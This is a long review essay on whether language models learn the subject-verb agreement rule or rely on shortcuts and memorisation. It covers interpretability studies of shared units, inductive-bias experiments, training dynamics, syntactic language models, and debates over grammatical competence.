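Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, object that the study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues doesn't verify that the units directly affect behaviour. That seems too strong, because the study did test the effect of removing units, but it tested each sentence type by removing that type's own units. Showing that the sharing matters would require removing only the units common to, for example, verbs and reflexive pronouns, and checking whether accuracy falls on both. Kryvosheieva and colleagues themselves describe their evidence as mainly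 correlational.

Kumon and Yanaka tested two phenomena other than agreement and found a shared mechanism for only one. They copied activations between sentences to find the components that matter for each. The first phenomenon was the link between a word like "who" and the gap it leaves later in the sentence, as in "the man knows who the teacher liked". In Pythia-1B, the same few attention heads handled this link in all seven constructions they tried. The second was the use of words like "any", which need a suitable context such as a negation or a question. They found no common mechanism for these words. The overlap study had found that phenomena were mostly separate, with agreement as the exception. The heads shared across the "who" constructions suggest that counting shared units may miss some mechanisms that causal tests can find.

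### Sharing between languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also looked for shared units across languages, using only Gemma. The average overlap with English agreement units was 10.0% for Russian and 2.2% for Chinese. Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, so the Chinese tests covered pronouns and the counting words that go with particular nouns.

For subject-verb agreement in number, the overlap between two languages ranged from none, for Tamil and Breton, to 71.8%, for Czech and Serbo-Croatian. Among the 57 languages with complete data on their grammar, pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more units. The researchers didn't separate the effect of grammar from that of other similarities between related languages, such as shared vocabulary and word endings, which could also increase the overlap.

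In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence from 29 languages and models from five families. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from, for instance, a prompt with "she" into the same prompt with "I", and measured how far this restored the verb form that goes with "she". The same heads tended to matter in different languages whose verbs change with the subject. Languages whose verbs don't change were less similar to this group in which heads mattered. English was in between, and closer to the first group when the verb needed its third-person "-s".

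The prompts all had the form "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", so the only possible subject was the pronoun right before the verb. The test shows that these heads help turn a subject's person and number into a verb ending in many languages, but it doesn't show whether they help identify the subject when there is a competing noun.

### German articles and the case for memorisation

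Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, also found a great deal of sharing, but they take it as evidence of memorisation. They studied the German singular words for "the", which depend on the noun's gender and its case (its role in the sentence):

| Case | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | der | das | die |
| Accusative | den | das | die |
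| Dative | dem | dem | der |
| Genitive | des | des | der |

"Der" is used for three combinations of gender and case. Two are feminine, but they otherwise have nothing grammatical in common. If a model uses gender and case to choose the article, one should be able to change the article for one combination without affecting an unrelated one that also uses "der". If it has memorised which articles go in which contexts, a change to "der" might spread to other uses of the word.

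The researchers calculated how each of a model's weights would have to change to make the model prefer a different article, for example "die" instead of "der" for feminine nouns in the genitive. They trained a small network to summarise these changes as a single direction. The training also included examples from all the other combinations of gender and case, for which the correct output was no change. Then they changed the model's weights slightly in that direction.

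In one German BERT model, this change raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points for feminine nouns in the genitive, as intended. But the probability also rose by 1.40 points in the feminine dative and by 0.66 points in the masculine nominative. Masculine singular nouns never take "die", so the masculine increase has no grammatical basis. In text chosen to have few clues to gender or case, the probability of "die" rose by only 0.18 points.

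Different changes that swapped the same two articles also affected many of the same weights. The researchers compared the 1,000 most affected weights for each change. Within a group that swapped the same articles, the most similar pair shared at least 75% of these weights on average across six models. In a control group whose changes involved different articles, the most similar pair shared 38.9%.

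Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. They describe the effects as a mixture, because some changes did spread along grammatical lines. The largest model, a 3.2-billion-parameter Llama, showed less spread between unrelated cells. Most changes in probability were below one percentage point, and the program that labelled gender and case was right on only 82% of the examples they checked.

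They also argue that if models don't learn such a small and regular system through rules, they don't learn more complex ones that way either. This doesn't follow, because even a native speaker has to memorise the table of articles. Nothing about the feminine dative predicts that its article will be "der". Nearly every English verb has the same single contrast in the present tense, which leaves much less to memorise.

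### Can overlap be evidence for both?

The two teams draw opposite conclusions from overlap, but they found different kinds of overlap, and a model could easily have both. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found units shared between tests with different words and related grammar, while Drechsel and colleagues found weights shared between cases with the same words and different grammar.

A program could analyse German perfectly and still use one entry for "der" with both feminine dative and masculine nominative nouns. Changing that entry would affect both cells, even though the program keeps them separate until it looks up the article. The spread of an effect from one cell to another is therefore weak evidence against a rule at an earlier stage. It does count against complete separation, since the researchers' training penalised changes to the other cells and still couldn't prevent them. But they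 searched for a single direction, and a model could separate the cells in a way that no single direction captures.

Using the same components for different constructions is also weaker evidence that a model follows the subject rule than it seems. Shared components make it less likely that the model has memorised each case separately, but they don't show which noun supplies the number. A model that followed the wrong rule, always making the verb agree with the nearest noun, could do so with one attention head for every verb and in every language.

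A model can follow one rule by several routes. Someone who remembers that 6 × 7 is 42 but works out 16 × 17 on paper is multiplying both times. Similarly, the 0-hop and 1-hop routes in Pythia-70M could follow the same agreement rule, one for subjects that are already in place and the other for subjects that attention has to fetch. A route follows the rule if it gets the verb's grammatical number from the verb's own subject. The 2-hop route does this for the main verb, but it also sends the same number to a verb with a different subject.

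One way to settle this would be to look for something that controls all the routes at once. Ravfogel and colleagues made BERT treat a verb as if it were inside a relative clause, which partly shifted its preference towards the other noun. If a similar change in Pythia-70M made the 0-hop, 1-hop and 2-hop routes all switch to the other noun, the three routes would share one way of identifying the subject. If each route needed a different change, the model would have several procedures that give the same answer on most sentences but not all.

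## What makes a model learn the subject rule instead of a shortcut?

A model learns agreement from text in which matching the verb to the nearest noun is nearly always right, so it isn't obvious why any model would learn anything better.

To study this, researchers train a model only on sentences where the subject rule and the shortcut give the same answer, such as "the keys to the cabinets are here", and then test it on sentences where they give different answers, such as "the keys to the cabinet are here". The training sentences fit both rules equally well, so researchers can tell from the model's answers which rule it tends to learn. This tendency is called an inductive bias. The T5 experiments also used this method, but T5 had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text, whereas most of the experiments below start with untrained networks.

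### Recurrent networks and the nearest noun

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks to change past-tense sentences to the present tense, using a miniature English of 75 words. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the subject rule gives "swims" and the nearest-noun heuristic gives "swim". The training examples included no sentences for which the two gave different answers.

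Eight designs of recurrent network learned the task, and all eight tended to make the verb agree with the nearest noun. The researchers trained each design 100 times, and the median run got the main verb right in 0% to 4% of the test sentences, depending on the design. The networks usually produced the right verb with the wrong ending, so scores this low mean that they were following the nearest noun.

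A network built around trees did far better. It combines words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, in an order that the researchers supply. To find out whether the tree-shaped computation or the information in the trees was responsible, McCoy and colleagues tested each without the other:

| Network | Information about phrases | Main verb right |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | none | 4% |
| Recurrent | brackets around each phrase in the text | 0% |
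| Tree-shaped | the same branching pattern for every sentence | 7% |
| Tree-shaped | the correct tree | 94% |

The network needed the correct tree, and its computation had to follow the tree's structure. This helps a lot because the tree groups "by the yaks" with "my zebra" before the network combines them with the verb.

Direct evidence for the subject rule was enough to overcome the recurrent networks' bias, however. When the training examples included sentences that only the subject rule could explain, a recurrent network got 91% of main verbs right. Another network learned the ambiguous task together with question formation. Its accuracy rose to 99% when both tasks used "do" and "does", probably because the question data happened to include sentences such as "my zebras by the yak do read".

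McCoy and colleagues concluded that humanlike generalisation may require built-in syntactic structure, at least for a learner that has only text. Later studies of transformers, summarised in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), had mixed results. Early ones found that transformers also preferred shortcuts based on word order. A 2023 study then found that they could switch to the structural rule if training continued long after they had mastered the training examples, and a 2024 study found that they did so only when they learned by predicting words. The preference also varies with the task. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025), transformers preferred the structural rule for forming German questions and passive sentences, but still preferred the nearest noun when changing tense.

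### Complex sentences in the training data

Qin and colleagues kept the same design and tense task but changed the sentences. They trained small transformers on two kinds. In one, a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinets are here". In the other, a relative clause does, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinets are here". Linguists call the second kind centre-embedded because one clause sits in the middle of another. All the nouns in each training sentence matched in number, so both kinds were consistent with the nearest-noun heuristic.

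The mix of training sentences still determined which rule the models learned. When 5% of them were centre-embedded, most models did worse than chance on test sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are here". As the share rose to 50%, most models began to get both kinds of test sentences right.

The researchers think relative clauses help because they vary in length and contain their own verbs. To predict every word of such sentences, a model has to keep track of which verb belongs to which subject, and it can do this more efficiently with a tree than with a list of recent words. Both kinds of relative clause helped, but those like "that unlock the cabinets" helped more than those like "that the bear uses".

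Success on relative clauses alone would be weak evidence for the subject rule. After "the keys that unlock the cabinet", a model could copy the plural from "unlock" to the main verb. It can't do this after "the keys to the cabinet", so the improvement on sentences with prepositional phrases is more convincing.

Chance also strongly affected which rule a model learned. Qin and colleagues trained 50 copies of each model, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. All the copies got every ordinary test sentence right, but some learned the structural rule, some learned the shortcut, and others kept switching between the two throughout training. We therefore can't infer much from one trained model about what its design or training text will usually produce.

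In a companion task that turned statements into questions, a greater variety of sentence structures also led models to apply a rule consistently, but the share of complex sentences determined which rule. With fewer than five different centre-embedded structures in the training data, the models memorised those structures and didn't extend the rule to unfamiliar ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more the models reliably settled on the structural rule. But when only 1% of the added statements were centre-embedded, greater variety made the models settle on the wrong rule.

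### Removing the evidence from ordinary text

These experiments used tiny vocabularies and artificial sentences. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with Wikipedia text. They removed sentences with a noun phrase between subject and verb, along with deeply embedded sentences, and trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on the rest. Training had two stages of 50 million tokens each, and the second always used the filtered English text, with most of the network frozen.

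When the first stage also used filtered English, the models got 56.0% of pairs right on a set of template sentences with attractors, where guessing gets 50%. When half of the first-stage sentences were of the kind the filter removes, accuracy rose to 61.5%. When the first stage used another language, including sentences of this kind raised accuracy in English by 1.7 points for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese.

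Shared vocabulary seems to explain much of this. When the researchers used English in both stages but gave every word a different token in the second, the benefit disappeared. Whatever these models had learned about agreement was tied to particular tokens. But even the models with direct evidence in English scored only 61.5%, so they had not learned much of a rule to transfer.

### Learning the rule from word pairings

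Familiar word pairings can let a model pass agreement tests without the subject rule, but in *Collocational bootstrapping*, Hobbs and McCoy propose that they can also help a model learn it. "Dog" goes with "barks" much more often than "couch" does, so a learner that reads "the dog on the couch barks" could infer that the verb belongs with "dog". From many such sentences, it might learn where in a sentence the verb's subject appears, and then apply this to any noun.

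For a model to learn the subject rule, the pairings between nouns and verbs must be neither too weak nor too strong. If every noun is equally likely with every verb, nothing marks out the subject, but if each verb always has the same subject, the model can memorise the pairs instead of learning the rule.

To see whether anything in between works, Hobbs and McCoy generated 12,000 different sentences for each training set, using 40 nouns and 40 verbs in singular and plural forms. A sentence could have a prepositional phrase before the subject, after it, in both places or in neither, as in "by the swimmer the singer by the dancer sings". All the nouns in a sentence had the same number, so the training sentences fitted the subject rule, the nearest-noun heuristic and the first-noun heuristic equally well. Each word was a single token, so the models couldn't use spelling cues such as the resemblance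 between "singer" and "sings" or the "s" at the end of plural nouns.

For each verb, the researchers ranked 30 nouns as possible subjects and kept the other 10 from ever appearing with it. They chose the subject of each sentence at random, with probabilities that depended on its rank *r*:

P(noun of rank r) = K / r^α

*K* is a constant that makes the 30 probabilities add up to 1. The exponent α sets how predictable the subject is. These shares follow from the formula:

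| α | Most common subject | Second | Thirtieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 1.4 | 41% | 15% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 83% | 10% | 0.003% |
| No variation | 100% | – | – |

The nouns in the prepositional phrases came from the same 30, but each was equally likely, at 3.3%. With α at 1.4, the noun most likely to be a verb's subject is therefore about 12 times as likely to appear there as in any given prepositional phrase. With α at 0, the two are equally likely, so a noun after "by" predicts the verb as well as the subject does.

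### Four tests of what the models learned

Hobbs and McCoy trained two-layer transformers with about 1.6 million parameters each. They trained ten for every value of α from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and ten more for the case with no variation. They tested each model on four sets of 1,000 pairs. Every test sentence had a prepositional phrase on both sides of the subject. A pair is "unseen" if the verb had never appeared with any of the nouns in the sentence.

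| Test | Example | Low α | α near 1.4 | High α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen pair, nouns match | near the fisher the bridger near the miner **listens** | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Unseen pair, nouns match | near the crafter the twirler near the singer **lassos** | high | high | falls |
| Seen pair, nouns differ | by the protectors the trader by the teachers **trades** | poor | high | near 100% |
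| Unseen pair, nouns differ | by the climbers the driver by the writers **hunts** | poor | near-perfect | poor |

Low and high values of α cause different failures. When α is low, the models see each verb with many nouns in training, so they learn that all singular nouns go with the same verb forms. But they don't learn which noun in the sentence determines the verb form, and they fail when the nouns differ in number. When α is high, the models learn that "trader" goes with "trades", so they can choose the right verb form despite the attractors. But they learn about each noun separately, which helps them little when "driver" appears with "hunts" for the first time.

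The last test requires both kinds of knowledge. Around α = 1.4, the models got nearly all of its sentences right. Matching the verb to the nearest noun, the first noun or the majority of the nouns would fail every time. Memorised pairs couldn't help either, because the models had never seen the verb with any of the three nouns.

Knowing that a model learned from word statistics doesn't settle whether it learned a rule or a list of pairs, although a common argument holds that such a model can only know word statistics. In this experiment, the frequencies of particular pairs were the only evidence that distinguished the subject from the other nouns, and the models used this evidence to learn something that they then applied to pairs they had never seen. The same kind of evidence produced either a rule or a list of pairs, depending on α, and only the tests with unseen pairs could show which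 a model had learned.

The successful models may still have learned something narrower than the subject rule. In this miniature language, the subject is always the one noun without "by" or "near" in front of it, so a model could pass every test by finding that noun. This method would not identify the subject of "are" in "the keys that the man holds are red", because neither "keys" nor "man" follows a preposition. The experiment shows that a model can learn a pattern that applies to new words, but it doesn't test relative clauses.

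### Does speech to children have the right statistics?

Hobbs and McCoy then looked at 4.7 million utterances that English speakers addressed to children up to eight years old. A program identified 2.8 million subject-verb pairs. For each of the 100 most common verbs, the researchers ranked the subjects by frequency, then averaged the shares at each rank. The formula fitted these averages best with α = 1.43, very close to the value that worked best in the simulation. The best-fitting α was 1.46 for speech to children in their first year and fell to about 1.25 for speech to the oldest children.

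The match is suggestive, but Hobbs and McCoy warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. Their artificial sentences had far fewer words than English and probably too many prepositional phrases before the verb. Real speech also includes past-tense verbs that don't show number, a few sentences that contradict the nearest-noun heuristic, and some attraction errors that support it. Children can also use intonation and what they see around them. The simulation shows only that a learner could succeed this way. Both children and networks trained on speech to children make attraction errors, which we wouldn't expect from the favourable value of α.

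The calculation also ignores whether different verbs have different favourite subjects, which the simulation depends on. Each verb in the artificial language had its own, but in speech to children, "you" could be the most common subject of many verbs. The averaged frequencies could then still give α = 1.43, even though hearing "you" would help very little in predicting the verb. It would be better to measure how much more often each noun is the subject of a particular verb than of verbs in general.

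### Shortcuts during training

Ordinary text contains some sentences that contradict the shortcuts, but not many. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett tracked what happens to the shortcuts as a model trains on more of this text. They used PolyPythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, whose developers had trained each size ten times and saved copies at many points during training. The test sentences either had the subject right before the verb or had a prepositional phrase between them.

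The models seemed to go through three phases. At first they preferred whichever form of the verb was more common, and so almost always chose "is" over "are". Between roughly 128 and 512 training steps, they began to follow the noun just before the verb. After that, they improved on all the sentences until the end of training. The table shows what a model would score if it followed each strategy perfectly:

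| Sentence | More common form | Preceding noun | Subject rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete **is** | right | right | right |
| The athletes **are** | wrong | right | right |
| The athlete near the bike **is** | right | right | right |
| The athlete near the bikes **is** | right | wrong | right |
| The athletes near the bikes **are** | wrong | right | right |
| The athletes near the bike **are** | wrong | wrong | right |
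| Average | 50% | 67% | 100% |

The average rises slightly from the first strategy to the second, but the results for individual sentences change completely. A model gets worse on the fourth row as it learns. Michaelov and Arnett found this drop in the real models, along with a matching rise for plural subjects followed by plural nouns. The pattern was reversed for most other verbs because their plural form is more common.

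One explanation is that models learn the frequencies of single words first, then of two-word sequences, then of longer ones. This would also explain why the second phase came later for verbs whose singular form takes two tokens. To add the final "s" of such a verb, a model has to look back past the stem to the noun. The last phase is the hardest to interpret, because the models might have learned the subject rule by then or might only have been using longer and longer sequences. Michaelov and Arnett do not settle which, and they describe their study as exploratory.

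This order makes sense for a system that learns to predict words, because each shortcut removes many errors at once and the remaining errors are in sentences that contradict it. This suggests that a model's attraction errors may be partly left over from an earlier phase of learning, although the study did not test that.

### Do models need built-in trees?

Early evidence suggested that trees helped, though they may be unnecessary if plain transformers can get from shortcuts to something like the rule. In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) returned to the 2016 Wikipedia test. They first found that ordinary LSTMs had done badly in 2016 partly because they were too small. An LSTM with 350 units, trained only to predict words, was wrong on 3.0% of sentences with one attractor and 13.8% of those with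 four. They also retested the large Google model and got an error rate of 8.0% with one attractor, compared with the 28.5% that Linzen and colleagues had reported.

They then tested recurrent neural network grammars, which build a tree while producing a sentence. When a phrase such as "the flowers in the vase" is complete, the network replaces its words with a single vector, so the verb comes right after that vector, however long the phrase was. These networks made about 30% fewer errors than the best LSTM on sentences with four or five attractors, but slightly more on sentences with one or none. An LSTM that read the same trees as extra symbols, without combining each phrase into one vector, did no better than an LSTM that read only words. This agrees with what McCoy and colleagues later found with brackets.

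Trees that a model learns on its own have been less useful. Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, tested a version of BERT that learns to group neighbouring words. It treated a relative clause as a single unit in about 5% of its trees. After training on ambiguous sentences, it detected agreement errors no better than an ordinary BERT. It scored 66% on a combined measure of precision and recall, and the ordinary BERT scored 67%. Both scored about 96% when the test sentences resembled the training ones.

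Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison so far in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*. Their models write out a tree along with the sentence, as in "(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)", where S marks a sentence and VP a verb phrase. The extra symbols also give a model more steps of computation, which alone could improve its results. To control for this, they gave other models meaningless "pause" tokens between the words. The table gives percentages correct on BLiMP and on the test suites by Hu and colleagues, both of which cover much more than agreement.

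| Parameters and training text | Test | Words only | With pauses | With trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million, BBC News | BLiMP | 70.8 | 70.9 | 81.0 |
| | Hu suites | 69.8 | 75.1 | 81.4 |
| 500 million, BBC News | BLiMP | 72.3 | 70.9 | 82.8 |
| | Hu suites | 80.9 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| 1 billion, educational web pages | BLiMP | 79.7 | 80.8 | 81.8 |
| | Hu suites | 88.0 | 86.5 | 90.0 |

At the largest size, models with trees scored only about two points higher than models with words alone. On 11 tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the best tree model scored 55.9% and the best pause model scored 55.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that models with trees may become less competitive as they grow.

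Model size may not be the main reason, though. The BBC collection held about 0.8 billion tokens and the web pages about 100 billion. On BLiMP, the advantage of trees stayed at about 10 points when the model became five times larger but the text stayed the same, and it shrank only when the text changed too. On the other suites, the advantage had already fallen from 12 points to 3 at 500 million parameters. More text probably gives a model much of the evidence that trees would otherwise supply, but a fair test would train models of one size on different amounts of the same text.

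The placement of the tree symbols mattered. In the smallest model, shuffling them lowered the BLiMP score to 67.8%, below that of the model with words alone. Unlike the LSTMs of 2018, these transformers benefited from trees written into the text even when nothing in their design forced them to combine phrases. Wang and colleagues suspect that the symbol closing each phrase serves as a place to summarise it, but they did not test this. A separate parser had to supply the trees in both training and testing, so the models with trees had help that a model reading plain text does not get.

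## Do these results amount to grammatical competence?

Plain transformers can learn something close to the subject rule without being given syntax trees. Researchers who accept this still disagree about whether it amounts to competence, the grammatical knowledge behind a speaker's performance. They disagree partly because they often don't separate whether a model has any abstract grammatical knowledge from whether it has the kind people have, or acquires it as children do. A model could have abstract knowledge that is unlike ours and that it learned in a way no child could.

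### The case for competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) credits models with "formal linguistic competence" in English, defined as knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities. The paper distinguishes this from functional competence, the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and social understanding. The distinction comes from studies of the brain. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language, yet some can still play chess and do arithmetic. By the same logic, a model's poor reasoning is not evidence of poor grammar.

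Besides agreement, their evidence includes some very rare constructions. English speakers accept "surprising though I know it may be", but a search of 7 billion sentences found only 58 examples of the construction. Models still show some sensitivity to it. A system that only tracked how often it had seen a pattern couldn't distinguish the construction from the many ungrammatical patterns that are just as rare.

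Mahowald and colleagues include statistical regularities in their definition of formal competence, so a model that relies partly on familiar wording can still have it. This broad definition makes the claim easier to defend. They add that people also use memorised phrases and other cues, so a humanlike model shouldn't depend on abstract rules alone. Someone who reserves "competence" for knowledge of the rules will want to know how much of a model's success comes from them.

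Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that models have learned real linguistic structure and bear on linguistic theory without replacing it. The article drew 25 commentaries. In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they reject an argument that they call the String Statistics Strawman:

1. A language is a system of rules that generates sentences from structures.
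2. Language models are statistical systems trained on strings of words.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that the statistics of strings can't characterise such a system.
4. Therefore language models don't have one.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a system can represent more than the material it learned from. Children learn language from sound, but nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. Nor do probabilities exclude rules, as this tiny grammar illustrates:

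sentence → singular subject + singular verb (probability 0.7)

sentence → plural subject + plural verb (probability 0.3)

With more rules for building subjects and verbs, the grammar would assign a probability to each sentence it generates, and the verb would always agree with the subject, however long the subject was.

This shows only that a statistical model could have a grammar. Futrell and Mahowald cite interventions on activations and a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues as evidence that models do learn one. Ahuja's team trained networks on English-like text in which every verb came right after its subject, and the networks still made the verb agree with its subject when another noun came between the two. But Qin and colleagues found that copies of one model learned different rules from the same data, which is a reason for caution.

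Steven Piantadosi made a much stronger claim in a 2023 manuscript, "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". According to Katzir, Piantadosi proposes that models such as GPT-3 are serious theories of human linguistic cognition, and better than those of generative linguistics. Generative linguistics, the tradition Chomsky founded, describes a language by the formal rules that generate its sentences. The best argument for Piantadosi's view is that large neural networks are the only systems known to produce and understand language at a human level, and formal grammars contributed little to building them.

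But a system that works isn't yet an explanation. GPT-3 can predict "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", but anyone explaining the prediction will need words like "subject" and "plural". Futrell and Mahowald object that discarding linguistic theory would leave researchers with no clear way to ask why human languages are the way they are. Ramchand (2025) also denies that models are a rival theory, but urges generative linguists to explain how competence connects to performance.

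### The case against

In replying to Piantadosi, Katzir relies partly on the objection that probability is not grammaticality and partly on the difference between competence and performance. A linguist can say that a speaker who makes a mistake knows the rule but ran out of memory. A network produces its right and wrong answers with the same weights, so it has no obvious boundary between its grammar and everything else. The best answer to this is that experiments can sometimes draw the boundary, as Solinsky and Pakhomov did when they removed one source of interference from Pythia-70M.

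Futrell and Mahowald count Danny Fox and Katzir's 2024 work and Lan, Chemla and Katzir's *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* among the arguments that models have not learned, or could never learn, the key properties of human language. The argument from the poverty of the stimulus is an old one for innate grammar. The reasoning is that if children regularly reach conclusions that the sentences they hear don't justify, they must bring some knowledge to the task.

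The weak point has always been measuring what the sentences justify, and neural networks offer a way to do it. A researcher can train a network on text and see what it learns. If the network fails to learn a pattern that children learn from the same amount of language or less, the text alone may not be enough to teach that pattern. Lan and colleagues apply this reasoning to the link between a word like "who" and the gap it leaves later in a sentence.

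A network's failure, however, depends on the network as well as the text, so another learner without built-in grammar might succeed on the same text. Futrell and Mahowald point out that networks with built-in trees learn somewhat more from a given amount of text but remain far behind children. They suspect that networks lack something more general, such as a better learning method or the sights and sounds that accompany speech. This dispute is mainly about how people learn, so Lan and colleagues could be right about children even if GPT-2 has an abstract rule for agreement.

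### Does a rule have to be exact?

Futrell and Mahowald report that, on one set of agreement sentences, GPT-2 preferred the correct verb after every plural subject but after only 79% of singular ones. If a rule must be exact, GPT-2 doesn't have this one. But they also compared the probability of the same verb after singular and plural subjects. "Is" was always more probable after the singular subject, and "are" was more probable after the plural subject in 95% of cases. The subject's number nearly always moved the probability in the right direction, even when other factors made the wrong verb more probable.

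Figures like these could come from an exact rule combined with other influences, or from a rule that itself works by degrees. People's judgments are ambiguous in the same way. Lappin describes experiments by Lau and colleagues in which people gave sentences graded ratings on a scale, although the same people can sort numbers cleanly into odd and even. Lappin leaves open whether the underlying grammar is also graded.

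Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, believe that grammatical knowledge is not a matter of degree. They cite studies in which breaking a syntactic constraint lowered acceptability ratings by more than sentence length and other non-structural factors could explain. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, a 2025 commentary, takes the opposite view. It notes that language models don't come with a yes-or-no definition of "learning a language", and it favours a graded notion of learning for people too.

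Graded categories cause a more specific problem for agreement. Papadimitriou and colleagues found in 2021 that BERT represents the subjects of active verbs with objects as more subject-like than the subjects of passive verbs. But English verbs agree with both kinds of subject in the same way, so "the keys were taken" needs a plural verb just as "the keys open the door" does. A graded category can support the subject rule only if the model's agreement is about as reliable with both kinds. A test could check this by scoring them separately.

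Futrell and Mahowald suggest another standard, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Aliens who knew only physics might predict that a clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but they would miss something that "she wants coffee" captures simply. Dennett calls such a useful simplification a real pattern, even if the underlying mechanism is messy. By this standard, the subject rule is real if it gives a simple and accurate account of which verbs a system chooses.

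A system can fail this test. Marvin and Linzen's four kinds of sentence with object relative clauses, such as "the authors that the minister likes laugh", allow a rough comparison. The table gives the average gap between the accuracy each description predicts and the accuracy people or the LSTM achieved.

| | Subject rule | Nearest noun half the time, otherwise singular |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14 points | 38 points |
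| LSTM without grammatical labels | 50 points | 9 points |

The subject rule describes people better than the shortcut does, but the shortcut better describes the LSTM. Neither description fits people or the LSTM exactly, so an inexact fit alone can't disqualify the LSTM. The comparison is biased toward the shortcut, which was based on the LSTM's own scores. A fair test would compare both descriptions on new sentences.

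### Can agreement stand in for syntax?

A model that had learned agreement perfectly would still have learned only one of many grammatical rules. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues studied whether the standard benchmarks test the others properly. They used BLiMP and Zorro, a similar benchmark with simpler words. Their main neural model was BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on speech to children. For comparison, they trained two 5-gram models on the same speech, one on the words and the other on labels such as "noun" and "verb".

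BabyBERTa averaged 79% on Zorro, well above the 5-gram models' 63% and 58%. But at least one 5-gram model beat it on 11 of Zorro's 23 sentence types and on about a third of BLiMP's 67.

The researchers also wrote simple rules by hand that ignore sentence structure. These rules scored 94% on Zorro and 84% on BLiMP. For example, one sentence type in Zorro can be solved by picking the sentence whose third-to-last word is *the*. In four of BLiMP's six subject-verb agreement sets, the verb comes right after its subject. In the other two, the subject is always the first noun, so the first-noun heuristic solves all six.

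People wrote these rules after seeing the test items, with a rule for each type of sentence. No model has that advantage, because a model has to handle every type without a label identifying it. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues don't claim that models use these rules. Their result means that a high score can't rule out shortcuts, which is a problem for using the average as a measure of syntax.

They recommend sentences that linguists have written for journal articles and a textbook. The collection has eight sentences of each of 519 types. On pairs from this collection, a simple word-counting model, which predicts each word from the previous two, did about as well as the BabyBERTa models once the researchers corrected its scores for length and word frequency. Across sentences with the same structure, the neural models' scores also varied more than people's ratings, by 0.45 to 0.55 standard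 deviations on average compared with 0.29. But the word-counting model's scores varied by only 0.33 when raw probability was used, so consistency doesn't prove grammatical knowledge either. All these neural models are small or old by current standards.

Newer models can also be better at agreement than at other constructions. In White and Arase's tests, rare words lowered performance less on agreement than on patterns tied to particular words. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found little overlap between the units for agreement errors and those for other errors. Agreement therefore represents syntax as a whole poorly, both in what models get right and in the components involved.

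Longer puzzles might test more than one ability at once. In *Blackbird Language Matrices* (Merlo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a model reads seven sentences like "the computers with the program are broken" and chooses the eighth from a list. Some wrong choices break agreement, and others break the pattern of singular and plural nouns, so the test separates grammatical errors from reasoning errors. Merlo and colleagues argue that only a system that represents the grammatical concepts can find the pattern. But the verbs in their printed example alternate between "is" and "are", so a model could get the last verb right without those concepts by continuing the alternation.

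### Does a rule need explicit symbols?

English speakers can make verbs agree with their subjects without being able to state the rule. A sensible requirement for a model is that it have an internal state that represents "the subject is plural", arises with any plural subject and determines the verb form. A table listing the right verb for each of a million sentences wouldn't meet this requirement, because it would store each verb separately, with no shared state for plural subjects.

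Futrell and Mahowald argue against any stricter standard. They say that if competence required a circuit that computes the rule exactly, brains wouldn't be competent either. They imagine a neuron whose activation is positive only when two words stand in a particular structural relation. Such a neuron would be strong evidence that the model had learned the relation, but they don't expect any real experiment to produce such a clean result.

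Neural and symbolic descriptions might also both be true. In *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026), McCoy argues that language models and generative theories are more compatible than they appear, because a network could implement the formal structures that generative linguists describe. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is possible and worth testing. They add that models' success more strongly supports theories that derive grammar from patterns of use, because those theories are closer to how the models learn.

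A causal requirement can be too lenient, since a sufficiently flexible search can find almost any rule in almost any network. A model can also meet the requirement only in part. Pythia-1B carries grammatical number through one channel in several constructions, and changing how BERT represents a clause shifts its choice of verb. Each finding shows part of what the rule requires, but in a different model. Nobody has yet found a single model in which one mechanism identifies the subject in every construction.

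Millière is more hopeful than Futrell and Mahowald that such experiments will reveal which procedure a model uses. Futrell and Mahowald expect less clear-cut answers.

### Knowledge like ours

Models learn from far more language than children do. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues estimate that an English-learning child hears about 10 million words a year. At that rate, BERT's 3.3 billion training words would take 330 years to hear, and Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion would take 140,000.

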